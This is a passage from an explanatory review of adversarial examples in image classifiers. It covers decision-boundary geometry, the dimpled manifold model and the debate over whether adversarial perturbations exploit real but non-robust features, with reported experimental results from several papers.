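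### Isolated pockets

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in "pockets", regions that the network mislabels and that random sampling around an image hardly ever hits. This would explain how a network can be accurate on new images and still have an error close to almost every one of them. They compared the errors with the rational numbers, which are fractions such as 3/7. A number picked at random between 0 and 1 is practically never rational, yet every number has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it.

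The comparison cannot hold exactly, because a network's scores change continuously. If the correct class is clearly ahead at an image, it stays ahead within some small distance, so errors cannot come arbitrarily close. Many small, separate pockets of error could still lie a little further out. In that case, a defence might correct them one at a time, or add a little noise to move an input out of its pocket. Neither would help much if the errors form a broad region behind a continuous boundary.

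### Fifty perpendicular directions

To find out which picture is right, Paiton and colleagues looked for the boundary in many directions from the same image. They used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, all of which their networks labelled correctly. For each image, they proceeded as follows:

1. Find the shortest perturbation δ_1 that changes the label and keeps every colour value between 0 and 1.
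2. Find the shortest perturbation δ_2 that does the same and is perpendicular to δ_1.
3. Keep adding perturbations, each perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

The search stopped at 50 directions, which it found for all 100 images. Each distance is an upper limit, since the search could have missed a shorter perturbation.

The table shows how many of the 100 images two ResNet-50 networks still labelled correctly after a step along the closest direction or the tenth. One network had ordinary training, and the other had adversarial training with an L2 budget of 0.5. The counts are converted from the results of Paiton and colleagues, who scaled them by each network's clean accuracy.

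| L2 length of step | Undefended, closest direction | Undefended, tenth direction | Adversarially trained, closest direction | Adversarially trained, tenth direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54 | 88 | 95 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 11 | 88 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 96 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 81 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 19 |

A step of 0.25 along the tenth direction, half the usual L2 budget, still made the undefended network mislabel 89 of the 100 images. The distance to the boundary grew fastest over the first few directions, then slowly. Even at the fiftieth direction, the perturbations for the undefended network were hard to see.

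Flat boundaries could not produce this many close directions. The shortest path to a flat boundary is perpendicular to it, and any direction at right angles to that path runs parallel to the boundary and never reaches it. In a network with ten classes, nine boundaries separate any one class from the others. If these were flat, they could account for about nine mutually perpendicular directions, so the remaining 41 or so require boundaries that curve around the image.

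Fifty close directions could still lead to fifty separate pockets of error, so Paiton and colleagues also followed 100 random mixtures of the directions they had found. If the pockets were separate, a path between two of them would miss both and go much further before reaching the boundary. Usually the boundary was only slightly further away along the mixtures, although some images had gaps where it was much further. This is good evidence that the errors near a typical CIFAR-10 image form a large connected region.

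There are two reasons for caution. Paiton and colleagues counted a mixture only if it reached the boundary before any colour value left its valid range. For the undefended network, this may have excluded up to 60% of the mixtures, and the boundary could be far away in those directions. The results also differed on MNIST, where the search found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of the digits, and most of the errors lay in thin regions between the boundary and the edge of the valid pixel range.

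### Curvature and the effect of adversarial training

The curvature of a surface measures how sharply it bends. A sphere of radius r has a curvature of 1/r in every direction, and a flat surface has a curvature of zero. A boundary in 3,072 dimensions has 3,071 curvatures at each point, one for each perpendicular direction along the surface. The boundaries of ReLU networks consist of flat pieces joined at sharp corners, so Paiton and colleagues used a smooth activation function to measure curvature. They studied ten directions for each of 50 images.

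At every point they measured, the boundary curved towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. It bent much more within the space of adversarial directions than within spaces of random directions. Random noise mostly moves an image in directions where the boundary hardly bends. This helps reconcile the fifty close directions with Ford and colleagues' finding that treating the boundary as flat predicts the effect of random noise fairly well.

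Adversarial training moved the boundary away from the images and made it flatter. The flattening was stronger near adversarial examples than at boundary points between two test images. The distance from an image to the boundary also varied less with direction. Larger perturbations began to show features of the wrong class, such as wheel-like shapes on a boat that the network labelled as a car.

The training method affected boundary distance and curvature much more than the architecture did. Undefended versions of ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70 had similar boundaries. Adversarial training also tended to increase the variety of wrong classes close to an image, but this effect was less consistent. The variety rose for eight of the ten classes in ResNet-50 and for only six in WideResNet-70.

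### Why random noise misses a nearby boundary

Random noise seldom produces adversarial examples, which is partly why Szegedy and colleagues inferred that these examples lie in small pockets. But random noise also seldom crosses a single flat boundary with errors everywhere behind it, because hardly any of the noise is directed straight at the boundary.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, put a limit on the probability. Suppose that a flat boundary lies at a distance ε from an image with n values, and that someone adds a random change drawn evenly from a ball of radius δ. The chance of crossing the boundary is at most

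½ × (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

They also tested this on networks that each distinguish two CIFAR-10 classes. About 90% of the correctly labelled test images had an adversarial example. For each of those images, they tried 2,000 random changes drawn from balls with a radius 2, 5 or 10 times the length of the adversarial perturbation. The last column of the table gives the median over several pairs of classes.

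| Radius of the noise, relative to the adversarial perturbation | Limit on the chance per draw for a flat boundary | Images mislabelled after at least one of 2,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6 × 10⁻¹⁹³ | 0.17% |
| 5 times | 3 × 10⁻²⁸ | 2.57% |
| 10 times | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 40.57% |

Random noise was very ineffective, though much less so than the formula predicts. With noise ten times as long as the perturbation, a flat boundary would cause errors on at most 0.02% of images, but the measured rate was 40.57%.

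One likely reason is that their attack followed only one gradient direction per image, so it could overestimate the distance to the nearest error. If the nearest error is half as far away as the attack estimated, the noise is 20 times as long as the shortest adversarial perturbation. Each draw then has about a 0.3% chance of crossing a flat boundary, and 2,000 draws would almost always find an error. Bends in the boundary could also contribute. On ImageNet, where each image has 150,528 values, noise ten times as long as the perturbation caused errors on only 2.5% of the images for one network and 1.4% for another.

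Sutton and colleagues also proved that a classifier with a flat boundary can be accurate, resistant to random noise and easy to attack at the same time. In their model, the points of each class fill a ball of radius 1, and the boundary lies halfway between the centres of the two balls. When the points are spread evenly in 3,072 dimensions, nearly all of them lie close to the plane that passes through their ball's centre parallel to the boundary. If the centres are 0.1 apart, at least 98.9% of points therefore get the right label. At least 98.9% are also within 0.1 of the boundary, so a change of that length in the right direction can push them across it. Random noise of length 1 causes errors on only about 2.5% of points.

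Random tests miss the vulnerability because there is a small gap between typical points and the boundary. In another version of the model, where the data came right up to the boundary, random noise caused errors at a rate that hardly changed with the number of dimensions.

This makes random noise a poor way to search for adversarial examples. Sutton and colleagues found that training with large random noise also hardly reduced vulnerability to them, and it greatly reduced accuracy. They also criticise randomised smoothing, arguing that finding a single error may take an enormous number of noisy copies. But calculating a smoothing certificate requires only an estimate of the vote shares, which doesn't depend on finding an error.

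### The dimpled manifold

Training constrains the boundary only on the data manifold, the thin part of input space that natural images occupy. Boundary tilting is one explanation of how this leads to adversarial examples. In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) propose another, in which the boundary follows the whole manifold closely and makes small detours around the images.

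Suppose that a number u describes each natural picture and that a second number, v, is zero in all of them. The data manifold is then the line v = 0. Cats lie at u = 1, 3 and 5, and dogs at u = 2, 4 and 6. Let g(u) be a smooth wave that equals −1 at every cat and +1 at every dog, and suppose that a network answers "dog" when the score

s = g(u) + 100v

is positive. The network labels all six pictures correctly. Along the manifold, a cat has to move by 0.5 to reach the boundary. Off the manifold, raising v by just over 0.01 turns the cat into a "dog", although the new picture is nowhere near any real dog. The boundary is the curve v = −g(u)/100. It never strays more than 0.01 from the line, passing just above each cat and just below each dog. Shamir and colleagues call these detours dimples.

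They think that training produces this shape in two phases:

1. In the clinging phase, the boundary starts some way from the manifold, so many images are on the wrong side of it. Training pulls the boundary towards those images and leaves it alone near correctly labelled ones, so it soon lies close to the whole manifold.
2. In the dimpling phase, training bends the boundary slightly around individual groups of images to put each on the correct side. A steep slope in the score across the manifold, such as the 100 in the example, means that very shallow bends are enough.

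The steep slope makes the network easy to train but also easy to fool. Adversarial training deepens the dimples. Replacing 100 with 10 in the example would move the boundary to 0.1 from each picture, but the boundary would then have to swing from 0.1 above the line to 0.1 below it between neighbouring cats and dogs. Shamir and colleagues suggest that adversarial training reduces clean accuracy because such sharp turns are harder to fit.

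The model also explains why perturbations for undefended networks look like noise. The perturbation moves a cat image off the manifold rather than along it towards real dogs. Once the dimples are deep enough, the shortest path across the boundary runs partly along the manifold, so perturbations for adversarially trained networks start to resemble the wrong class. The wheels that appeared on boats in Paiton and colleagues' work fit this prediction.

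### Testing the dimpled manifold

Shamir and colleagues observed both phases in small networks trained on a line in two dimensions and on a plane in three. In a CIFAR-10 network, they could measure only the average distance from test images to the boundary. It dropped within the first few epochs and then fluctuated without falling further, as the model predicts. But the distance was already small before training, as expected from the theorems about networks with random weights, so the boundary had little room to move closer to the images.

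They also split adversarial perturbations into a part along the manifold and a part perpendicular to it. They approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into fewer numbers and then reconstructs it. The perpendicular part was much larger and was almost enough to change the label by itself. The part along the manifold barely affected the scores but made visual sense. For example, when the attack turned an 8 into a 2, that part darkened strokes to open the loops of the 8. Attacks restricted to the manifold needed much larger changes than attacks that had to leave it.

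These results are less decisive than they look, because a random direction would also be almost perpendicular to the manifold. Shamir and colleagues note that autoencoders typically use 10 to 100 times fewer dimensions than the image has. A random direction would therefore have only about 1–10% of its squared length along the manifold. If a boundary were nearly flat and its gradient pointed in a random direction, an attack along the manifold would have to be about 3 to 10 times as long as an unrestricted one. The measurements support the dimpled manifold specifically only if they show a stronger effect than a random direction would.

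The model also does not easily explain the fifty directions. Shamir and colleagues mostly describe two classes with one boundary, and they expect the boundaries between different pairs of classes to be roughly perpendicular. If each boundary were nearly flat across the manifold, ten classes would again give only about nine close directions. Fifty would require the boundary to bend in directions perpendicular to the manifold as well, and the model does not explain why it would.

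Shamir and colleagues' main open problem is why adversarial examples transfer between networks. They hope the shared shape of the manifold will help explain it, since the boundaries of different networks trained on similar images would have to follow the same surface. However, this does not guarantee that two networks' boundaries lie in the same direction from each image.

### Errors on the data manifold

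*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) found that networks make errors on the manifold of natural images as well as off it. A defence that moved each input back to the nearest natural image before classifying it would therefore not prevent all adversarial examples.

A clean test requires a dataset whose manifold is known exactly. One dataset built for this purpose contains the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated by random amounts. A program generates each image from a font, a letter and a few numbers for the transformation, so the manifold consists of all the images the program can produce.

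They first ran an ordinary attack and looked for the image on the manifold closest to each adversarial example. It was almost always the original image, so the perturbations had left the manifold nearly at right angles, as the dimpled manifold model predicts.

Then they restricted the attack to the manifold by changing the numbers from which the program generates the image, rather than the pixels. Every result was therefore still a properly drawn letter of the same class. The attack still found errors, but they were harder to find. Stutz and colleagues found similar errors on handwritten letters and digits, clothing and faces, where they had to learn an approximate manifold from the images. One attack removed the tail of a handwritten 8. The approximation was poor for faces, and most of the altered faces did not look realistic.

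Stutz and colleagues trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images. With more images, test error fell and attacks on the manifold succeeded less often, but ordinary attacks on networks without adversarial training succeeded about as often as before. They concluded that errors on the manifold are ordinary test errors that an attacker has searched for. Errors off the manifold are a separate problem, which better accuracy on new images does not solve.

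This is strong evidence against the view that all errors lie off the manifold, and Gilmer and colleagues had already found errors on the manifold in their concentric spheres task. It is weaker evidence about adversarial examples within a small budget. Stutz and colleagues limited changes to the numbers that generate the image, not to its pixels, and even a slight rotation can change many pixels greatly. Some of the errors on the manifold may therefore lie outside the budgets defences normally consider. Most of the adversarial errors in Kindermans and Staats' artificial visual task were also off the manifold.

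The results also suggest why adversarial training reduces accuracy. A network trained on off-manifold images has to learn both the original task and how to handle patterns that never occur in natural images. On the synthetic letters, adversarially trained networks matched the clean accuracy of ordinary ones when they had 1.5 to 2 times as much data. When Stutz and colleagues trained on on-manifold adversarial examples instead, clean accuracy improved, especially with little data.

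### How much of input space a class occupies

The accounts so far describe the boundary near natural images. Salvatore and colleagues look at the whole region that a network assigns to a class. They define this region as every possible input x to which the network gives the class a probability above 0.9:

{x : p(class | x) > 0.9}.

A network's perceptual manifold for a class is the set of all images that the network confidently assigns to that class. For "cat", this includes ordinary photographs of cats, but also some images that look like static.

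Their main hypothesis is that this region extends in far too many directions. To measure the number of directions, they collect images from the region and calculate how much the images vary in each of D perpendicular directions. If the variances are λ_1 to λ_D, the participation ratio is

(λ_1 + λ_2 + … + λ_D)² / (λ_1² + λ_2² + … + λ_D²).

The ratio equals D if the images vary equally in all directions and 1 if they vary in only one. With three variances of 10, 1 and 1, it is 12²/102 ≈ 1.4, because most of the variance is in one direction.

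To collect images from the region, they start from random noise, with every colour value drawn evenly between 0 and 1. They then use a version of projected gradient descent, with no limit on the size of the change, to raise the probability of the chosen class until it exceeds 0.9. They repeat this for up to a million starting images.

| Images | Participation ratio | Number of values per image |
|---|---|---|
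| Natural CIFAR-10 images of one class | about 10 | 3,072 |
| Confident region, undefended CIFAR-10 network | about 3,060 | 3,072 |
| Confident region, most robust CIFAR-10 networks | about 250 | 3,072 |
| Natural ImageNet images of one class | about 20 | 150,528 |
| Confident region, undefended ImageNet network | over 130,000 | 150,528 |

CLIP, a model that matches images with written descriptions, gave a similar result. The participation ratio was above 135,000 for images that CLIP matched strongly with "a photo of a bedroom", and about the same for images it matched strongly with a string of meaningless letters.

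Among 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the ones with higher robust accuracy tended to have lower participation ratios, although Salvatore and colleagues do not report a correlation coefficient. The starting noise also had to change more to enter the confident regions of the more robust networks. The squared L2 size of this change was close to zero for the networks with the highest participation ratios and about 600 for those with the lowest. Robust ImageNet networks showed the same pattern.

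The images collected from the undefended network were indistinguishable from noise. For the most robust networks, some of the classes with the lowest participation ratios produced recognisable animals, including a deer from a region with a ratio of 80. The search started from noise and optimised only the network's confidence, so high confidence must have required deer-like features.

### The distance to an ellipsoid

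Salvatore and colleagues argue that a region extending in more directions comes closer to every point in the space. They illustrate this with an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, that extends in d of the D dimensions and is completely flat in the others. Its centre is a random point in the space of images. For another random point, they estimate the average squared distance to the ellipsoid as

(D − d)/6 + max{0, √(d/6) − R}²,

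where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term covers the D − d dimensions in which the ellipsoid has no thickness, because the squared difference between two random colour values averages 1/6. The second term covers the other d dimensions, in which the point is typically √(d/6) from the centre. It counts only if the point lies beyond the ellipsoid's surface.

They drew the radii evenly from 6 to 30, which gives R ≈ 19.3. With D = 3,072, the formula gives the following distances:

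- For d = 20, the first term is 3,052/6 ≈ 509. The second is zero, because √(20/6) ≈ 1.8 is less than 19.3. The squared distance is therefore about 509.
- For d = 3,060, the first term is 12/6 = 2. The second is (22.6 − 19.3)² ≈ 11, so the squared distance is about 13.

The plotted simulation agrees with the first result, at about 500, but gives about 50 for ellipsoids with nearly the full number of dimensions. The formula gives too low a value because it replaces the ellipsoid with a sphere of radius 19.3. A random point may fit within the long radii but still stick out past the short ones. Calculating the average distance to the ellipsoid itself gives about 53 for d = 3,060, so the simulation seems to be right.

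The squared distance still falls by a factor of about ten, which supports the general argument. But a squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7.1, which is 14 times the usual L2 budget and four times the L2 length of the largest change that the usual L∞ budget allows. In this model, even a region that extends in nearly every dimension does not produce adversarial examples within either budget. Real undefended networks have much closer errors, so the number of dimensions alone cannot explain how close they are.

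### Whether high dimension causes the vulnerability

The correlation across the 18 networks does not show which property affects the other, or whether both have a common cause. Adversarial training, for example, pushes wrong labels away from images, which could both make a network more robust and shrink its confident regions. Salvatore and colleagues point out that nobody had trained these networks to have a low participation ratio, but this only rules out deliberate selection.

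The way the images are collected is a bigger problem. The starting noise varies equally in all 3,072 directions. For an undefended network, the search needs to change each image only slightly, so the images it collects are still almost pure noise. A million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, because a finite sample slightly underestimates the true value of 3,072. The reported figure of about 3,060 is practically the same.

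The result would probably be very different if the search started from natural images. A tiny change to a photograph of a dog is enough to make an undefended network label it "cat" with confidence, so the collected images would vary in much the same way as the original photographs. Their participation ratio would be close to that of natural images, even though the network and its region were the same. Salvatore and colleagues repeated the search from natural images to measure distance. The distance from natural images was slightly shorter than the distance from noise, and the two were strongly correlated across networks. This supports using noise to compare distances, but it does not check the participation ratio.

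A high participation ratio also does not mean that a region fills the space. For example, 3,072 short line segments that cross at one point, one along each axis, together have a participation ratio of 3,072 but no volume. The regions where the network is confident in each of the ten classes cannot overlap, because two classes cannot both have a probability above 0.9. On average, each region therefore fills at most a tenth of the space.

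Salvatore and colleagues used a second measure of dimension, which compares the distances from each collected image to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. It gave at least 500 for the undefended network, about 150 for the most robust ones and about 20 for natural images. The figures for networks are lower bounds, because the number of images needed for a reliable estimate grows exponentially with the dimension. These estimates were still rising at a million images, although the networks' ranking by dimension stayed the same.

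A network's probabilities change continuously with its input, so an input with a probability above 0.9 can move slightly in any direction within the valid range and stay above 0.9. Every non-empty confident region therefore has the full 3,072 dimensions, in both robust and undefended networks. Differences between the estimated dimensions must reflect how thick the regions are in different directions and where the search enters them.

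The threshold of 0.9 also affects the networks unequally. Undefended networks often give test images a probability of 95% or more, while robust ones typically give correctly labelled images only 60–70%. A robust network's region therefore excludes most ordinary photographs of the class. Dividing all of a network's scores by a constant greater than 1 would lower its confidence and shrink the region without changing its labels or robust accuracy.

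Salvatore and colleagues show that undefended networks make confident errors on inputs close to random noise as well as on inputs close to photographs, and that robust networks make fewer of them. This extends the known vulnerability to a much larger set of inputs, but does not establish that high dimension causes it. A direct test would be to train networks to have a lower participation ratio, without adversarial training, and check whether their robust accuracy improves.

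## Features that predict the class but are easily changed

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that a nearby decision boundary may result from the network learning something true, whereas most of the explanations so far treat it as a mistake. In their view, images contain faint patterns that people can't see but that predict the class in both the training set and new images. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network uses these patterns as readily as it uses ears or tails. An attacker can reverse them with a small perturbation.

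Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, found that networks are easiest to attack in the directions they use to classify. Adding or subtracting the same pattern of faint streaks made one CIFAR-10 network classify pictures of birds as frogs.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the dataset. Suppose there are two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and let E stand for the average over all images.

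- A feature is useful if E[y × f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ above 0, so that it tends to have the same sign as the label.
- It is robustly useful if E[min over allowed δ of y × f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ above 0, so that it still tends to match the label after the worst allowed perturbation of every image.
- It is useful but non-robust if it meets the first condition and the worst perturbations make the average in the second condition negative.

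For example, let feature A be +1 for every dog and −1 for every cat, and suppose an attacker can change it by at most 0.1. Its usefulness is 1 without an attack and 0.9 under attack, so it is robust. Feature B has the right sign for 80% of images, so its usefulness is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If an attacker can change it by 1.5, its usefulness under attack is 0.6 − 1.5 = −0.9. B is therefore non-robust, and it usually points to the wrong class under attack.

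These formulas also cover combinations that most people wouldn't call real patterns in the data. In the earlier example of a tilted boundary, the score was s = u + 100v, where u separated cats from dogs and v carried no information about the class. That score is useful because of u and non-robust because of v, so it counts as a non-robust feature. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, calls the definition vacuous because every dataset has such features. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their formulas allow these combinations but say that their experiments rule them out.

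### A dataset stripped to robust features

The first experiment tests whether changing only the training images can make ordinary training produce a robust network. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the CIFAR-10 training set as follows:

1. Train a network adversarially with an L2 budget of 0.5. The outputs of its second-to-last layer, g(x), serve as its list of robust features.
2. For each training image x, pick another training image at random as a starting point.
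3. Change the starting image by gradient descent for 1,000 steps, until its features are as close as possible to g(x).
4. Give the result the label of x.

The random starting image may contain non-robust patterns, but they are unrelated to the label, so learning them does not help a network predict it. A control experiment repeated the procedure with the features of an undefended network.

| Training images | Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 0.5 |
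|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Rebuilt from the robust network | Ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Rebuilt from the undefended network | Ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

A network trained in the ordinary way on the images rebuilt from the robust network was fairly robust, although its training never included an attack. Vulnerability therefore depends partly on the data. The control images mostly look like the random images they started from, so their labels seem wrong to people, yet a network trained on them labelled 87.68% of normal test images correctly.

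The robustness is weaker than it first appears. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with L∞ attacks. The network's robust accuracy was 42.2% at a budget of 3/255 but only 2.0% at the usual 8/255, where adversarial training gave 61.6%. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested such networks with AutoAttack. The best network for L2 changes had a robust accuracy of 18.93% at a budget of 0.5, close to the original result.

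### Learning from images with the wrong labels

The second experiment asks whether adversarial perturbations contain information about normal images. It goes as follows:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image, choose a target class.
3. Perturb the image, with an L2 budget of 0.5, until the network assigns it to the target class.
4. Label the perturbed image with the target class. A picture that still looks exactly like a cat might now have the label "deer".
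5. Train a new network from scratch on these images and labels only.
6. Test it on the normal test images with their correct labels.

Ilyas and colleagues chose the target class at random in one dataset. In the other, they always used the next class in the list, so every cat was labelled "deer" and every deer "dog".

| Training set | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
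|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, next class in the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most surprising, because the new network labelled 43.7% of the test images correctly. If it had learned only what people can see in its training images, it would have labelled every normal cat as a deer and got almost nothing right. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in normal images of the target class.

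This result also shows that the tilted boundary cannot be the whole explanation. If the perturbation had changed only v, the new network could have learned to use either v, which is useless on normal images, or u, which now goes with the wrong label, and neither would have helped on the test set.

The random version is weaker evidence, because perturbations can also contain traces of robust features. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can move it by 0.1. After random relabelling, the feature has no connection with the labels. The attack then moves it by 0.1 towards each new label, which creates a faint connection that a network can learn. To measure this effect, Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a linear classifier on ten features that were provably robust to L2 changes of 0.25. Its accuracy on normal test images was 23.5% after training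 on the random version and 6.81% after training on the fixed version, compared with 10% for guessing. This test suggests that robust features explain part of the 63.3% accuracy on the random version but none of the 43.7% on the fixed version.

Another comment, *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* by Eric Wallace, suggests that the new network simply copies the old one, whose answers supply the labels. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) replies that the experiment also works when the two networks have different designs, so the new network must be copying the features the old one used rather than its weights. Copying those features would help on normal images only if they were useful there.

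The account simply explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Two networks trained on different samples of the same kind of image will learn many of the same non-robust features, so a perturbation that reverses these features fools both. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the images with fixed wrong labels. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by adversarial examples from the original network. This gives the account a considerable advantage over explanations based on overfitting, which have trouble accounting for transfer.

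Training on images from strangers also carries a risk. Nakkiran points out that an attacker could perturb every training image towards the next class and leave all the labels correct. The network would then associate the non-robust features of cats, for example, with the label "bird". By symmetry with the second experiment, it would give 43.7% of normal test images the label of the previous class.

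### Adversarial examples without useful features

Nakkiran showed that other adversarial examples contain no such features. The method changes what the attack looks for. An ordinary attack on a network f minimises the loss for the target class. Nakkiran's attack also uses ten other networks f_1 to f_10, trained on the same task from different random starts, and minimises

L(f, x, target class) + average over i of L(f_i, x, true class).

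The attack therefore looks for an image that f misclassifies but the other ten networks still label correctly. If a perturbation added real features of the target class, the other networks would presumably respond to them too.

| L∞ attack at 8/255 | Ordinary attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fools a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy on normal images after training on relabelled examples | 23.7% | 2.5% |

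Nakkiran's attack succeeded almost as often as the ordinary one, but its examples did not transfer to other networks, and a new network trained on them learned nothing useful about normal images. The new network labelled 75.9% of normal test images as the next class, which is what a person would learn from looking at the training images. This also counts against the idea that the new network merely copies the attacked one, because the labels of Nakkiran's examples matched the attacked network's answers as well as those of the ordinary examples did.

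A second test used data with no fragile patterns. Each image was entirely black (−1) or entirely white (+1), apart from random changes of up to 0.1 in each pixel, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A classifier that averages the pixels can resist any change of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels. Changing each pixel by 0.01 then flipped the network's answer for almost every test image. The network had been robust after one pass through the data, so the vulnerability came from memorising the wrong labels, as in Sanyal and colleagues' experiments.

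Engstrom and colleagues agree that adversarial examples can be faults of a particular network, which they call bugs, and say they never meant to claim otherwise. They claim that fixing all the bugs would leave the non-robust features in place. They also note that Nakkiran's results strengthen the link between transfer and features, since the examples that did not transfer were the ones from which networks learned nothing. Their view seems right, but it leaves open how common each kind of adversarial example is.

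### Usefulness under other kinds of training

Li and colleagues question whether a pattern that helps a network classify images is a real feature at all. A meaningless mark added to every training picture of a cat would also help, but only because of the labels. They therefore tested whether features stay useful when a network learns without labels. They compared four kinds of training:

- ordinary training with labels;
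- contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image;
- masked image modelling, which trains it to fill in hidden parts of an image;
- the training used for diffusion models.

Li and colleagues used Ilyas and colleagues' method to rebuild images from either robust or non-robust features, then trained networks on them in four ways. They trained a linear classifier on each network's internal outputs and divided its accuracy by the accuracy that the same kind of training reaches with normal images. A feature's score is the lowest of the four ratios. On CIFAR-10, robust features scored 0.791 and non-robust features 0.307, although the two are about equally useful if you consider only training with labels. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for one kind of training. Adversarial examples also transferred well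 between network designs trained with labels, but poorly between kinds of training.

The result limits how general these features are, but it weakens the original argument less than the title suggests. Non-robust features only need to predict the labels of new images for a classifier to come to depend on them, and the relabelling experiment shows that they do. A network that fills in missing parts of a picture may ignore a very faint pattern that predicts the class well, because the pattern hardly affects the reconstruction. Still, the poor transfer between kinds of training suggests that what a network learns depends on its task as well as its data.

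### How robust and non-robust features overlap

Non-robust features could be accidents of the dataset, unrelated to anything people recognise, or small pieces of recognisable things, such as a few pixels of a dog's nose. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) call the second kind entangled with robust features, and tested for it by combining the two experiments. They trained networks on the perturbed images with wrong labels, so that only non-robust features could help on normal images. They then tested the networks on images rebuilt from the features of a robust network, in which only robust features should be useful.

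If the two sets of features had nothing in common, networks trained on random wrong labels should do no better than guessing, and networks trained on fixed wrong labels should do worse, because the visible features are paired with the wrong class in training. On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, the networks trained on random wrong labels reached 21–23% on test images rebuilt from robust networks, and those trained on fixed wrong labels reached 11–14%. The corresponding figures for a set of nine ImageNet classes, where guessing gives about 11%, were 24–31% and 22–24%.

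The margins are small for CIFAR-10 and clearer for ImageNet. They suggest that at least some non-robust features are parts of robust ones. If so, a defence cannot simply filter out the non-robust features, because it would also remove parts of the robust features it needs to keep. Springer and colleagues also found that adversarial examples made with robust networks transfer better than those made with ordinary ones, which fits this idea. An attack on a robust network has to change larger patterns, which contain the small patterns that other networks use.

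### How many adversarial examples use features

Crawford and colleagues developed a way to tell feature-based adversarial examples from bugs. They train four more networks of the same design as the attacked one, from different random starts, and average their predictions. They then compare the averaged predictions for the original and the attacked image, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

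score = (distance between the predictions for the original and the attacked image) / (average distance for two normal images of those classes).

A score of 1 means that the other networks respond to the perturbation as strongly as they do to the difference between, say, a normal cat and a normal dog. A score near 0 means that the perturbation hardly affects them, so it exploits a fault found only in the attacked network. The table shows how many successful attacks on CIFAR-10 networks scored below 0.10.

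| Network | L∞ budget | Robust accuracy | Successful attacks scoring below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| Undefended | 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| Undefended | 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| Undefended | 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 5/255 | 78.8% | 42.8% |
| Adversarially trained | 8/255 | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| Adversarially trained | 16/255 | 14.2% | 24.5% |
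| Adversarially trained | 32/255 | 1.4% | 3.5% |

Very small attacks on an undefended network mostly exploit bugs, while attacks at the usual size limit almost always use features. On the defended network, however, more than a third of the successful attacks at 8/255 hardly affected the other four networks, which also had adversarial training. Defended networks therefore seem to fail because of both bugs and features.

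The undefended network still has the bugs at the larger budget, even if their share is low, because every perturbation within 1/255 is also within 8/255. The attack finds features when it has room to change them. The five networks also have the same design and training set, so a wrong label that all of them memorised would look like a real feature in the score.

Two further results support the distinction. Crawford and colleagues applied small random rotations, crops and colour changes to attacked images. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label about 95% of the time, while those made with Nakkiran's method kept it only 4% of the time and returned to the correct label about 86% of the time. The second result indicates that a defence can remove many bugs without making the features more robust. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights whose loss stays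 low when the weights change slightly, cut the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8% and raised robust accuracy there from 66.5% to 79.1%. But the average L2 change needed to alter the features stayed at 0.38, whereas adversarial training raised it to 1.61.

The same measure helps explain why the dataset of robust features gave so little protection at 8/255. Most of the successful attacks on networks trained on it used features that predict the class. When Crawford and colleagues used one of these networks to rebuild the dataset, the images looked much like those from an undefended network. The network had still learned non-robust features, even though its training images were made from robust ones. A dataset does not determine which features a network learns, so the data alone cannot explain the vulnerability.

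### Superposition

Superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, may explain what happens inside the network when an attacker changes its features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied superposition in very small networks and suggested a link with adversarial examples.

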